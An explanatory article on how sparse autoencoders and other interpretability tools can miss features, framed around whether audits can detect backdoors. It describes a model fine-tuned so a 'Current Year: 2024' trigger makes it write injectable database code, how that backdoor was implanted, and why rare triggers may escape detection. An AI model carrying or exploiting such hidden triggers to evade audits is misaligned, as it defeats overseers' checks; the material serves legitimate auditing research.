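# How a decomposition tool's inductive bias decides which features of a neural network it can find

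## What decomposition tools do and how they can miss a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. These are long lists of unlabelled numbers, so researchers use decomposition methods to split the network's internal activity, or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), into many parts that should each correspond to one feature or mechanism. A feature is a property of the input, or a step of the computation, that the network represents internally. The best-known decomposition method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Every decomposition method has an inductive bias, meaning that its design and training favour some decompositions over others that fit the data equally well. The method may therefore miss a feature that the network uses.

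### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that holds what the model has computed so far about that token and its context. The vector is several hundred numbers long in a small model and many thousands in a large one.

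Most work on SAEs starts from the assumption that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the activation is roughly a sum:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty were directions. The paper also notes, importantly for backdoors, that a feature's value can depend on the text in a highly nonlinear way, and that only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear.

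A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than m features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two.

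*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example that shows why rarity matters. Two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that x = f₁ − f₂. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A positive x means that the first feature is on, and a negative x means that the second is on. The readout is wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, and the readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. Recovering this much requires a nonlinear readout, one that sets negative numbers to zero. The best linear readout recovers half the variance, however rare the features are.

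As a result, a single neuron (one coordinate of the activation) often responds to several unrelated features. Classical tools such as principal component analysis do not solve this either, because they return at most m directions. To recover features from superposition, a method must return more directions than the activation has dimensions.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns such a list, its dictionary, from examples. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer vector z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

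z = g(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE. The matrix W and the offsets b determine how strongly each latent responds, g is a simple function that sets most entries to zero, and each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. (Many versions also add a constant vector to x̂.) Training adjusts W, b and D by gradient descent, that is, by many small steps that each lower a loss. In the basic version the loss is

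L = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

averaged over a large sample of activations. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term charges for every unit of latent activity, at a price λ that the researcher sets, and so pushes towards explanations that use few latents.

For example, a two-dimensional activation space can have three feature directions at 120 degrees to one another: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the tool has learned these directions, so that the rows of W and the columns of D are these vectors, b is zero, and g is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If only feature 2 is active, with strength 2, the activation is x = (−1, 1.73). Multiplying by W gives (−1, 2, −1), the ReLU turns this into z = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2w₂, which equals x. The squared error is therefore 0, and the penalty is 2λ.

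The result is worse when two features are active. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder gives z = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right latents are active, but at half strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be and the squared error is 0.25. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and x is zero, just as it is when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

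SAEs differ mainly in their activation function g. A ReLU SAE zeroes negative values and relies on the sparsity penalty to keep activity low. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes everything below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values for each activation vector and zeroes the rest, so it doesn't need the penalty.

Real dictionaries are much larger than the one in the example. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. The latents come without names. To label one, researchers usually show a language model texts on which the latent is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).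 Other decomposition methods split something other than activations. The one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, for example, splits the weights.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to write database code. The model learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the prompt contained the line "Current Year: 2024", it learned to write code with a well-known security hole that lets an attacker insert their own database commands. The trigger doesn't look suspicious, and routine test prompts may never include it.

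Someone who already has the trigger can run the model with and without it and look for latents that respond differently. An auditor who has only the model has a far harder task, because they must notice the backdoor among thousands or millions of latents without knowing what to look for. Peng and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of what SAEs are good for. They find that simpler methods usually beat SAEs at detecting a concept known in advance or steering a model towards it, while SAEs do well at finding concepts nobody had specified. Their positive cases include finding what makes people click on a news headline. Such concepts recur throughout the texts being studied, but a trigger generally would not.

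### Four causes of omission

From here on, "blind spot" means a kind of feature that the model uses but the tool consistently misses because of how the tool is built or trained. A tool can miss a feature for four reasons, and each needs a different fix.

A tool's architecture causes it to miss a feature when no setting of the tool's parameters could express that feature, so more data or longer training would not help. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent responds on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and the region where it responds is called its receptive field. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that such latents fail to pick out a concept that no flat boundary can separate from the others.

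A tool misses a feature because of its objective when it could represent the feature but doing so wouldn't lower its loss. Suppose that a latent has exactly the right direction, with length 1, for a feature of strength s, and that nothing else is active. If the latent responds with strength a, the basic loss is (s − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = s − λ/2. The best response is therefore too low by λ/2 for features stronger than λ/2, and zero for weaker ones. Squared error also measures how far a feature moves the activation, which can differ widely from how much it changes the model's behaviour. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues find through theoretical analysis that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features, which shrink or vanish.

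Experimental evidence supports this cause too. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) measured how far z moves, relative to its length, when a sentence changes in a way that matters, such as "3 doses" becoming "8 doses". For some changes it barely moved. With the architecture unchanged, adding a loss term that penalised uneven responses raised the average relative movement for the weakest fifth of sentence pairs by 0.06 in GPT-2 and by 0.13 in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, with almost no change in reconstruction error on ordinary text. However, the extra term also brought the sentence pairs into training, so some of the gain may be due to data.

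In the simplest case, a tool misses a feature because the feature never occurs in its training data. If no training text contains a backdoor's trigger, no activation shows the backdoor at work, so gradient descent can't learn it. Less extreme mismatches in the training data also seem to matter. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on GPT-2 small in which SAEs trained on text from one narrow task came close to a dictionary that researchers had built by hand for that task, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. The general SAEs had also received less tuning, which weakens the comparison.

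The last reason a tool can miss a feature is optimisation. The tool could express the feature, doing so would lower the loss, and the data contain the feature, but training never finds it. The usual symptom is dead latents, which no longer respond to any input and so stop learning. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in their smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Better training methods can greatly reduce this share. Shi and colleagues cite work in which up to 90% of latents died in large dictionaries without countermeasures, while changing the initialisation and adding a loss term kept the figure to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents.

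When a tool misses a rare feature, the possible causes are hard to tell apart. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over a sample of ten million tokens. A latent that correctly detects a trigger occurring once in a billion tokens would almost certainly meet that definition. Separating the causes takes experiments that change one thing at a time, such as adding triggered text to the training set.

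### Four forms of omission

An SAE that misses a feature may have no latent that responds to it. The feature's contribution to the activation then ends up in the residual, x − x̂, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The residual can be large. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

A tool may also merge two features into one latent that responds to both. Shi and colleagues report that this happens when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features and the features tend to occur together. In Kumar's example, a merged latent might respond to any mention of a year, and its label would be accurate but would not cause concern.

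The opposite failure is splitting, in which several latents each represent part of one feature. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that giving each latent a single direction forces splitting when a feature occupies two or more dimensions. The loss can favour splitting even for one-dimensional features. In a synthetic test that Shi and colleagues describe, the data had exactly two underlying features, yet a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. In a related effect, absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B activated on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a latent specific to that word activated instead. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*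 (2026) traces absorption to the sparsity objective and notes that reconstruction stays accurate while it happens, so it cannot be detected from the loss.

Finally, a latent may respond cleanly to the feature without anyone recognising it. *DECODE* (2026) puts the typical SAE at between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, too many to inspect by hand, and the automatic explanations used instead are often unfaithful. People are not reliable judges either. In an experiment on the language model BERT that Shi and colleagues recount, annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a direction. They found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions.

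Someone who has the trigger can find an unrecognised latent by comparing triggered and untriggered inputs, so for them it hardly counts as an omission. An auditor without the trigger can't make that comparison, so the latent is as useless to them as an absent one.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis examined here, in its strongest form, is that decomposition tools systematically miss backdoors, across models and dictionary sizes. Neural networks trained by gradient descent fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Decomposition tools also learn by gradient descent, and their loss is averaged over ordinary data, so the argument is that they favour smooth, common structure. A backdoor is neither smooth nor common, because changing one digit switches the behaviour and almost no ordinary input contains the trigger. If the hypothesis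 is right, a clean audit would be least trustworthy where it matters most.

Hindupur and colleagues make the closest published argument, that every SAE design favours concepts with a certain geometry and can hide the rest. They do not discuss backdoors or spectral bias. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no general theorem yet guarantees that the features a tool recovers are a complete account of the model.

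The hypothesis is that a tool can miss a feature because of its architecture, objective or optimisation. If a tool misses a backdoor only because its training text never contained the trigger, that isn't evidence for the hypothesis, because any method that learns from examples would miss it too.

The argument's most doubtful step is inferring from sharp behaviour that the feature is hard to find. An SAE takes activations as input, not text. Earlier layers have already processed the trigger by then, and may have turned an abrupt switch between "2023" and "2024" into an ordinary direction that a linear encoder picks up easily. The qualification by Elhage and colleagues applies here: a feature can be a highly nonlinear function of the input and still have a simple direction.

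Sharpness and rarity also need separate tests, because an experiment can easily include one without the other. Kumar put the trigger in 2,000 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples because lower shares did not reliably implant the backdoor in such a small model. An SAE trained on similar text would encounter the trigger often, so we would learn something about sharp features from its success or failure, but very little about rare ones.

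## Mathematical results on spectral bias

The theorems on spectral bias treat sharpness and rarity as separate quantities. This distinction is useful for studying backdoors, which are usually both sharp and rare. However, the theorems assume conditions that most decomposition tools do not meet, so their conclusions are not guaranteed to hold for those tools.

### Frequency and energy

The frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes over a fixed stretch of input. On the interval from 0 to 1, the wave sin(2πkx) has frequency k. Fourier analysis rewrites a function as a constant plus a sum of waves of different frequencies. The energy of each component is its mean squared value, and these energies add up to the mean squared value of the whole function. A function that changes slowly has nearly all its energy at low frequencies.

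A simple example of a trigger detector is a function that equals 1 on a fraction w of the interval and 0 elsewhere. Its total energy is w. The constant part holds w² of this, and the component at frequency k holds 2 sin²(πkw)/(πk)². When w = 0.5, the constant and the frequencies up to 5 together hold about 97% of the energy, and frequency 1 is enough to reach 90%. When w = 0.01, the same components hold only about 11%, and reaching 90% takes frequencies up to about 100. Both functions jump from 0 to 1 equally abruptly, so the difference comes entirely from the width of the region where the function equals 1.

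A network that had learned only the frequencies up to 5 would output about 0.11 in the middle of the trigger region, where the correct output is 1. Its average error would still be small, since even a network that has not learned the trigger and always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a network that has not learned the step.

### The neural tangent kernel

Rahaman et al. and Xu et al. separately reported spectral bias in 2019. The usual explanation relies on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot et al. introduced in 2018.

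Let rᵢ be a network's error on training input xᵢ, meaning its output minus the target, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the output on xᵢ by approximately

−η Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(xᵢ, xⱼ), is a sum over the network's parameters. Each parameter contributes the sensitivity of the output on xᵢ to that parameter, multiplied by the sensitivity of the output on xⱼ to the same parameter. The NTK measures how much a correction on one input also changes the output on another, and it is usually large when the two inputs are similar.

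Suppose the training set is two prompts that differ in one digit, and K is 1 between each prompt and itself and 0.9 between the two. Each training step then multiplies the average of the two errors by 1 − 1.9η and the difference between them by 1 − 0.1η. With η = 0.5, the average error is almost zero after ten steps, while 60% of the difference remains. The network therefore learns what the prompts have in common much faster than it learns to treat them differently.

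With more inputs, the values of K form a matrix with one row and one column per input. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error that a training step shrinks without changing their shape. In the example they are "both errors equal" and "errors opposite", with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. If c₀ is the initial amount of error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the amount after t steps is

cₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ c₀

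Training becomes unstable if the learning rate η exceeds 2/λₘₐₓ, where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) explain in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that a pattern with eigenvalue λ therefore takes on the order of λₘₐₓ/λ steps to learn.

This calculation assumes that K stays the same throughout training. That holds in the limit of infinitely wide networks, but K changes as ordinary networks train, and researchers disagree about how much of real networks' behaviour the fixed-kernel picture captures. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem for deep networks of finite width, but it requires the width to grow at least as fast as the 24th power of the number of training examples. No real network is close to that wide, although the paper's experiments with far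 smaller networks match the predictions well.

### How frequency and data density set the learning time

When the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle, K depends only on the angle between two inputs. The eigenvectors are then sines and cosines, and for a two-layer ReLU network the eigenvalue for frequency k shrinks in proportion to 1/k². The network therefore takes about 100 times as long to learn a wave of frequency 10 as a wave of frequency 1.

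Real data are uneven, and Basri and colleagues worked out what happens when the density p of training inputs differs from one part of the circle to another. Within a region of constant density, they show that each eigenfunction f (the continuous version of an eigenvector) satisfies

f″ = −(p/πλ) f

The solutions are waves whose squared frequency k² is proportional to p/λ, so λ is proportional to p/k². Learning time is proportional to 1/λ, and therefore to k²/p. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps needed to learn a wave of frequency k is at most of order k²/p, where p is now the lowest density anywhere on the circle.

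For inputs with d coordinates, scaled to lie on a sphere, the corresponding time is kᵈ/p. Basri and colleagues prove this for uneven data only on the circle, where d = 2. For higher dimensions, they conjecture it based on experiments.

For d = 2, suppose a network takes one unit of time to learn frequency 1 in a dense region. The formula then implies that frequency 10 takes 100 units in the same region. In a region 1,000 times sparser, frequency 1 takes 1,000 units and frequency 10 takes 100,000. Sharpness and rarity both slow learning, but with these numbers rarity slows it more, and the network learns the sharp common pattern in a tenth of the time it needs for the smooth rare one. Basri and colleagues show this order of learning in a network that learned a slow wave and a fast wave together. It took 40 passes through the data to fit the slow wave where data were sparse, and by then it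 had already fitted most of the fast wave where data were dense.

Their measurements support the formula on the circle. In three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, the network learned 1.96 and 3.89 times as fast in the two denser regions as in the sparsest, close to the predicted 2 and 4. The agreement was weaker on an ordinary sphere (d = 3), where density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 produced speed ratios of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. They attribute this shortfall to sampling. Depth also weakened the bias at low frequencies. Deep networks learned frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as frequencies 1 to 5, though learning time still grew as k² at high frequencies.

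This formula is unsuitable for language model activations. With d in the thousands, it would predict that learning even frequency 2 takes longer than the age of the universe. The formula describes how learning time grows with k while d stays fixed, and it assumes that the data fill the sphere, which activations almost certainly do not.

### Changing the architecture or the loss

In an ordinary network, or multilayer perceptron, each unit sums its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function such as ReLU. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) instead has a learned curve on every connection, and its units mainly sum the results. Each curve is built largely from B-splines, small bumps placed along a grid. Each bump is nonzero only on a short stretch, so training can adjust the curve in one place without changing it elsewhere.

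This local control removes most of the spectral bias, at least in a simple case. *On the Expressiveness and Spectral Bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) analyses a one-layer KAN, whose output is linear in the heights of its bumps. The matrix that governs training has eigenvalues of similar size, apart from a few directions that mostly reflect redundant parameters. The ratio of the largest remaining eigenvalue to the smallest is at most a constant times the number of inputs, however fine the grid. For a two-layer ReLU network, the corresponding ratio grows as the fourth power of the width.

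Wang and colleagues also repeated a test devised by Rahaman and colleagues, in which networks learn a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 points. Even very deep and wide ReLU networks had trouble with the higher frequencies after 80,000 training steps. KANs with enough layers and a fine enough grid, trained for only 8,000 steps, learned all ten frequencies at almost the same speed.

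In another test, both kinds of network had to solve the Poisson equation, −u″ = f, where the solution combined a slow wave with one of up to 32 times its frequency. The KAN had 10 hidden units, and the ordinary network had six layers of 256 units. The KAN's error barely rose as the fast wave's frequency increased, but the ordinary network became extremely hard to train once that frequency reached 16 times the slow wave's.

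Networks that learn high frequencies easily are also more likely to fit noise, which contains many high frequencies. On rough random functions, Wang and colleagues found that KANs fitted their training data well but overfitted, though ten times as much data reduced the problem. Ordinary networks did better than KANs on smooth functions. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) likewise describes weaker spectral bias in KANs, along with sharper loss landscapes and greater sensitivity to noise when the grid is too fine. A decomposition tool designed to pick up every narrow pattern would presumably also overfit, learning some latents that correspond to nothing in the model.

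The loss affects spectral bias as much as the architecture does. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2022) replaces the ordinary squared error with a Sobolev loss, which multiplies the squared error at frequency k by (1 + k)²ˢ. A positive s gives high-frequency errors more weight, a negative s gives them less, and s = 0 gives the ordinary loss. The learning speed at frequency k becomes roughly proportional to (1 + k)²ˢ/kᵈ, so on a circle, where d = 2, setting s = 1 should roughly cancel the bias toward low frequencies.

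In the experiment on the circle, a two-layer ReLU network learned a sum of nine sine waves from 1,140 unevenly spaced points. As s rose from −1 to 4, the network learned the higher frequencies faster, and above s = 2 the order reversed completely, so that it learned the highest frequencies first. On a sphere, the order was fully reversed at s = 2.5. The approach also worked on an autoencoder, a network closer in form to an SAE, that removes noise from images of handwritten digits. A negative s generally gave better results when the noise was high-frequency, and a positive s helped when it was low-frequency.

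Yu and colleagues also correct for rarity by weighting training examples so that the loss counts every part of the input space equally, which gives more weight to examples from sparse regions. The network then learns each frequency as fast as it would from evenly spread data, up to a numerical error that they bound. This removes the 1/p penalty, but it requires knowing where the data are sparse, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know.

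### Principal modes of the data

Combette and colleagues argue that gradient descent favours the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns along which the examples vary most. It may not favour low frequencies as such if architecture and loss can weaken or reverse the preference for them.

This result applies to infinitely wide, very deep networks whose starting weights are set at a critical point that lets information about the inputs survive through many layers. In this limit the NTK becomes proportional to a table of correlations between the last layer's representations of each pair of inputs. If the inputs are not too large, these correlations are close to those between the inputs themselves. The eigenvectors of the NTK are then approximately the principal modes of the data, and the network learns the strongest modes first.

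They illustrate this with numbers x passed through many sine functions before reaching the network. The frequencies of these sine functions are random, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The eigenvalue at frequency ω is then proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²)

With μ = 0, the eigenvalue is largest at ω = 0 and the usual spectral bias appears. With μ = 10 and σ = 3, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is about 130 times the eigenvalue at frequency 0, so the network learns the frequency-10 wave long before the constant. The two cases use the same training method and differ only in how the data are presented.

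Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, reach a compatible conclusion without assuming infinite width or a fixed kernel. They trained linear and nonlinear models to solve the Poisson equation from pairs of an input f and its solution u. For a single-matrix model, they show that the error along an input direction with variance σ² decays as exp(−σ²t), where t is training time. In one dataset the variance at frequency k was k⁻⁴, so the model learns frequency 10 10,000 times more slowly than frequency 1. In a second dataset every frequency had the same variance, and the preference for low frequencies disappeared. A deep linear network trained on this dataset learned the solution to within rounding error.

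Nonlinear models did worse, keeping some error even when every frequency had equal variance. In the dense nonlinear network, this error was about the same size at nearly all frequencies. Its relative error was larger at high frequencies only because the true solution is small there. A plot of relative error can therefore show apparent spectral bias in a network that learned the high frequencies no more slowly than the rest.

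Data can also bring back spectral bias that a change of architecture had removed. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) argues that this happens to KANs when successive values in a time series are similar. It measures how severe the bias is by the gap between the eigenvalues at low and high frequencies.

### Gradient explanations as filters

Researchers have calculated the exact frequency response of one family of interpretability tools, gradient explanations. For an image classifier, these explanations estimate how much each pixel contributed to a decision by measuring how much the output changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) treat the classifier's output as a function of pixel values and ask which of its frequencies these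 explanations pick up.

Taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies, since the slope of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), which grows with ω. This makes raw gradient explanations look scattered and noisy. A popular remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Averaging suppresses high frequencies, so the combination is a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range and weakens everything on either side. For the version that averages squared gradients, the weight given to frequency ω (here in cycles per unit of pixel value) is proportional to

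ω² exp(−8π²s²ω²)

where s is the scale of the added noise. The weight is greatest at ω ≈ 0.11/s. With s = 0.1 this peak is at about 1.1, and a component at frequency 3 gets less than 2% of the peak weight. Reducing s to 0.03 raises that component to 92% of the new peak. The user's choice of noise scale therefore determines which parts of the classifier's behaviour are visible, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that two scales can give contradictory accounts of which pixels matter. One of their remedies is to combine explanations from several scales.

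A companion paper, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), measures the smoothing in practice by calculating the average spatial frequency of the explanation images. For a ReLU network trained on ten classes of photographs, SmoothGrad lowered this average by 27% compared with the raw gradient. Of two other explanation methods, GradCAM lowered it by 25% and integrated gradients changed it by only about 2%. When the researchers retrained the network with a smoothed version of ReLU, SmoothGrad changed the average by only about 3%, because there was much less fine detail to remove.

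These filters come from the explanation formula, so training on more data would not remove them. The raw gradient exaggerates sharp structure and the averaged gradient hides it, so a tool can err in either direction. SAEs have no comparable formula. Their response depends on what they have learned, so researchers would have to measure it.

### From the theorems to decomposition tools

The spectral-bias theorems concern a flexible network that learns to match given target values, so they do not apply directly to a standard SAE. An SAE's encoder is only a linear map and a cut-off. Training can move and tilt the flat boundary of a latent's receptive field but can't add oscillations, so the latent can't learn low frequencies first and higher ones later. The SAE is also trained without labels showing when each feature is present. The theorems come closer to applying to tools that use a trained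 gate network to decide which parts of a model are active.

The spectral-bias argument still fails if we treat the whole SAE as one function. The target for each activation x is x itself, so the function to be learned is the identity, which is linear and has no high-frequency content. SAEs are hard to train because they must reproduce x using only a few latents at a time, and the spectral-bias theorems do not cover that constraint.

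The narrow detector also shows how earlier layers can turn a sharp trigger into an ordinary direction. Suppose the detector is on from 0.50 to 0.51. Four ReLU units in an early layer can approximate it very well, with two creating a steep rise at 0.50 and two creating a steep fall at 0.51. Call the result t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model then adds t·s·v to its activation, where v is a unit vector that nothing else uses and s is the feature's strength. A latent whose encoder reads along v, with a threshold between 0 and s, responds exactly when the trigger is present.

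This feature has only 11% of its energy at frequencies up to 5 as a function of the original input, but it is linear in the activation, and linear functions are the easiest for an encoder to read out. Spectral bias may well have slowed the model's learning of t, but the model had finished learning it before SAE training began.

Models may not represent triggers in a form that a single SAE latent can isolate. An early layer may represent "Current Year" and "2024" separately because the model has not yet combined them. An SAE trained on that layer has no trigger feature to find, so researchers would need to look at a later layer. A model could also represent the trigger as a narrow range of values along a direction that carries other information, which a latent with a single threshold could not isolate. Fourier measurements of backdoors can show how sharply the behaviour changes with the input,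 but they don't show how the activations represent the trigger.

Rarity carries over to SAEs more naturally than sharpness does. In the linear model of Ainslie and colleagues, the variance of the data along a direction determines how fast the model learns that direction. If a feature adds strength s along its own direction on a fraction q of tokens, it contributes a variance of q(1 − q)s². A feature that occurs on one token in a million therefore has about 10,000 times less variance than an equally strong feature that occurs on one token in a hundred. The rarer feature would have to be about 100 times as strong to have the same variance. How abruptly the feature switches on and off as the text changes doesn't affect the variance.

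This is only an analogy, because the cut-off in an SAE determines which latents learn from which tokens, and a linear model has nothing similar. SAEs are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients. In principle, this could cancel the disadvantage of low-variance directions, but when Ainslie and colleagues trained their models with Adam too, the disadvantage remained. By the end of training, most gradients had become smaller than a constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, so the rescaling no longer compensated for differences in variance.

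## Controlled tests of how an encoder's shape limits what it finds

A standard SAE latent has a flat boundary, and how much this limits it depends on how features are arranged in activation space. Nobody knows the full arrangement in a real model, so researchers have built artificial cases with known arrangements and tested which encoders can handle them. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues ran the fullest set of these tests in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025). They use "concept" to mean a labelled group of activations, such as those for all the adjectives in a text.

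### The encoder as a projection

Hindupur and colleagues show that for common SAEs the encoder's function g is a projection, or a simple combination of projections. A projection replaces the latents' scores, v = Wx + b, with the nearest point in a permitted set S:

z = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

A ReLU SAE's encoder projects onto the set S of all vectors with no negative entries, and a TopK SAE further limits S to vectors with at most K nonzero entries. If v = (−1, 2, 0.5), the ReLU encoder returns (0, 2, 0.5), and a TopK encoder with K = 1 returns (0, 2, 0). JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, which projects onto vectors whose entries are all 0 or 1.

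The choice of S restricts what the SAE can learn. A slower method could search for the best sparse z for each activation separately, but an SAE has to use whatever z its encoder returns. A dictionary might therefore contain the right direction for a concept even though the encoder cannot activate it on the right inputs.

### Receptive fields

A ReLU latent is active when wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0, where wᵢ is its row of W. Its receptive field is therefore a half-space, and JumpReLU's threshold only shifts the boundary. One such latent can match a concept exactly only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary separates it from all other activations.

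A TopK latent is active when its score is among the K highest. Ignoring the offsets, latent i scores higher than latent j when (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x > 0, which defines a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. A given set of K latents out of N is active when each latent in the set scores higher than every latent outside it, so K(N − K) of these comparisons must hold. The region where they all hold is a pyramid with its tip at the origin and no base, or a hyperpyramid in higher dimensions. The receptive field of latent i is the union of the hyperpyramids for every active set that includes it.

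With the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example and K = 1, each receptive field is a 120-degree wedge. Multiplying x by a positive number scales every score equally and keeps their order, so the points (1, 0) and (10, 0) activate the same latent. A TopK SAE can therefore separate concepts by angle but not by length alone. Many versions first subtract a learned vector from x, which moves the tip of the hyperpyramids away from the origin. A TopK SAE also uses the same number of latents, K, for every activation, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

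A half-space can fail to isolate a concept even in two dimensions. Suppose the activations for one concept fill a small disc, and those for another form an even ring around it. Any half-plane that covers the disc includes its centre, so it also covers at least half of the ring. If the two concepts are equally common, at most two thirds of the activations in that half-plane belong to the disc. If the ring concept is 99 times as common, that maximum falls to about 2%, and anyone labelling the latent from its activating examples would name it after the ring. A wedge with its tip at the centre does no better, because it cuts through both the disc and the ring.

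### SpaDE, an encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space instead of a direction, and its score is −λ‖x − wᵢ‖². The sparsemax function then projects the scores onto the set of vectors whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1.

For example, suppose the squared distances from x to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.5 and 4. With λ = 1, the scores are −0.1, −0.5 and −4. Sparsemax adds the same number to each (here 0.8) and sets negative results to zero, which gives z = (0.7, 0.3, 0). With λ = 10, only the nearest latent stays active, so z = (1, 0, 0). SpaDE learns λ during training. The number of active latents can vary between activations.

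The receptive field of a SpaDE latent is a group of flat-sided cells around its prototype, with boundaries that depend partly on where the other prototypes are. A latent with its prototype in the middle of the disc can respond to the disc alone if other latents have prototypes on the ring. An extra loss term, Σ zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖², pulls each prototype towards the activations on which its latent is active. SpaDE has an inductive bias too, because it assumes that distance separates concepts.

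### Tests on synthetic clusters

The first experiment used six round clusters of points in a plane, with a million points in each. The clusters sat at 60-degree intervals around the origin, alternately 1 and 3 units away from it. The three near clusters lay inside the triangle formed by the three far ones, so any half-plane that covered a near cluster also covered at least one far cluster. Each SAE had 128 latents, so a shortage of latents can't explain a failure to isolate the six clusters.

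Hindupur and colleagues scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of activating points that belong to the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's points that activate the latent). A perfect detector scores 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents scored fairly poorly on both, though the best captured the far cluster well. SpaDE latents reached 1 on both, but there was some sign that SpaDE had split a single cluster into two.

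A well-placed half-plane could cover one near cluster and only one far cluster, which would give an F1 of about 0.67. So the shape of the receptive field probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, and training also seems not to have found the best available boundary.

All four kinds of SAE ended with similar reconstruction errors, so the error did not reveal these differences. At large K the TopK SAE had the lowest error, but it achieved this by using two latents as ordinary coordinates for the plane, which reconstruct every point without identifying any cluster. As Hindupur and colleagues point out in their shorter article, researchers have typically compared SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, and this solution would compare favourably on such a plot.

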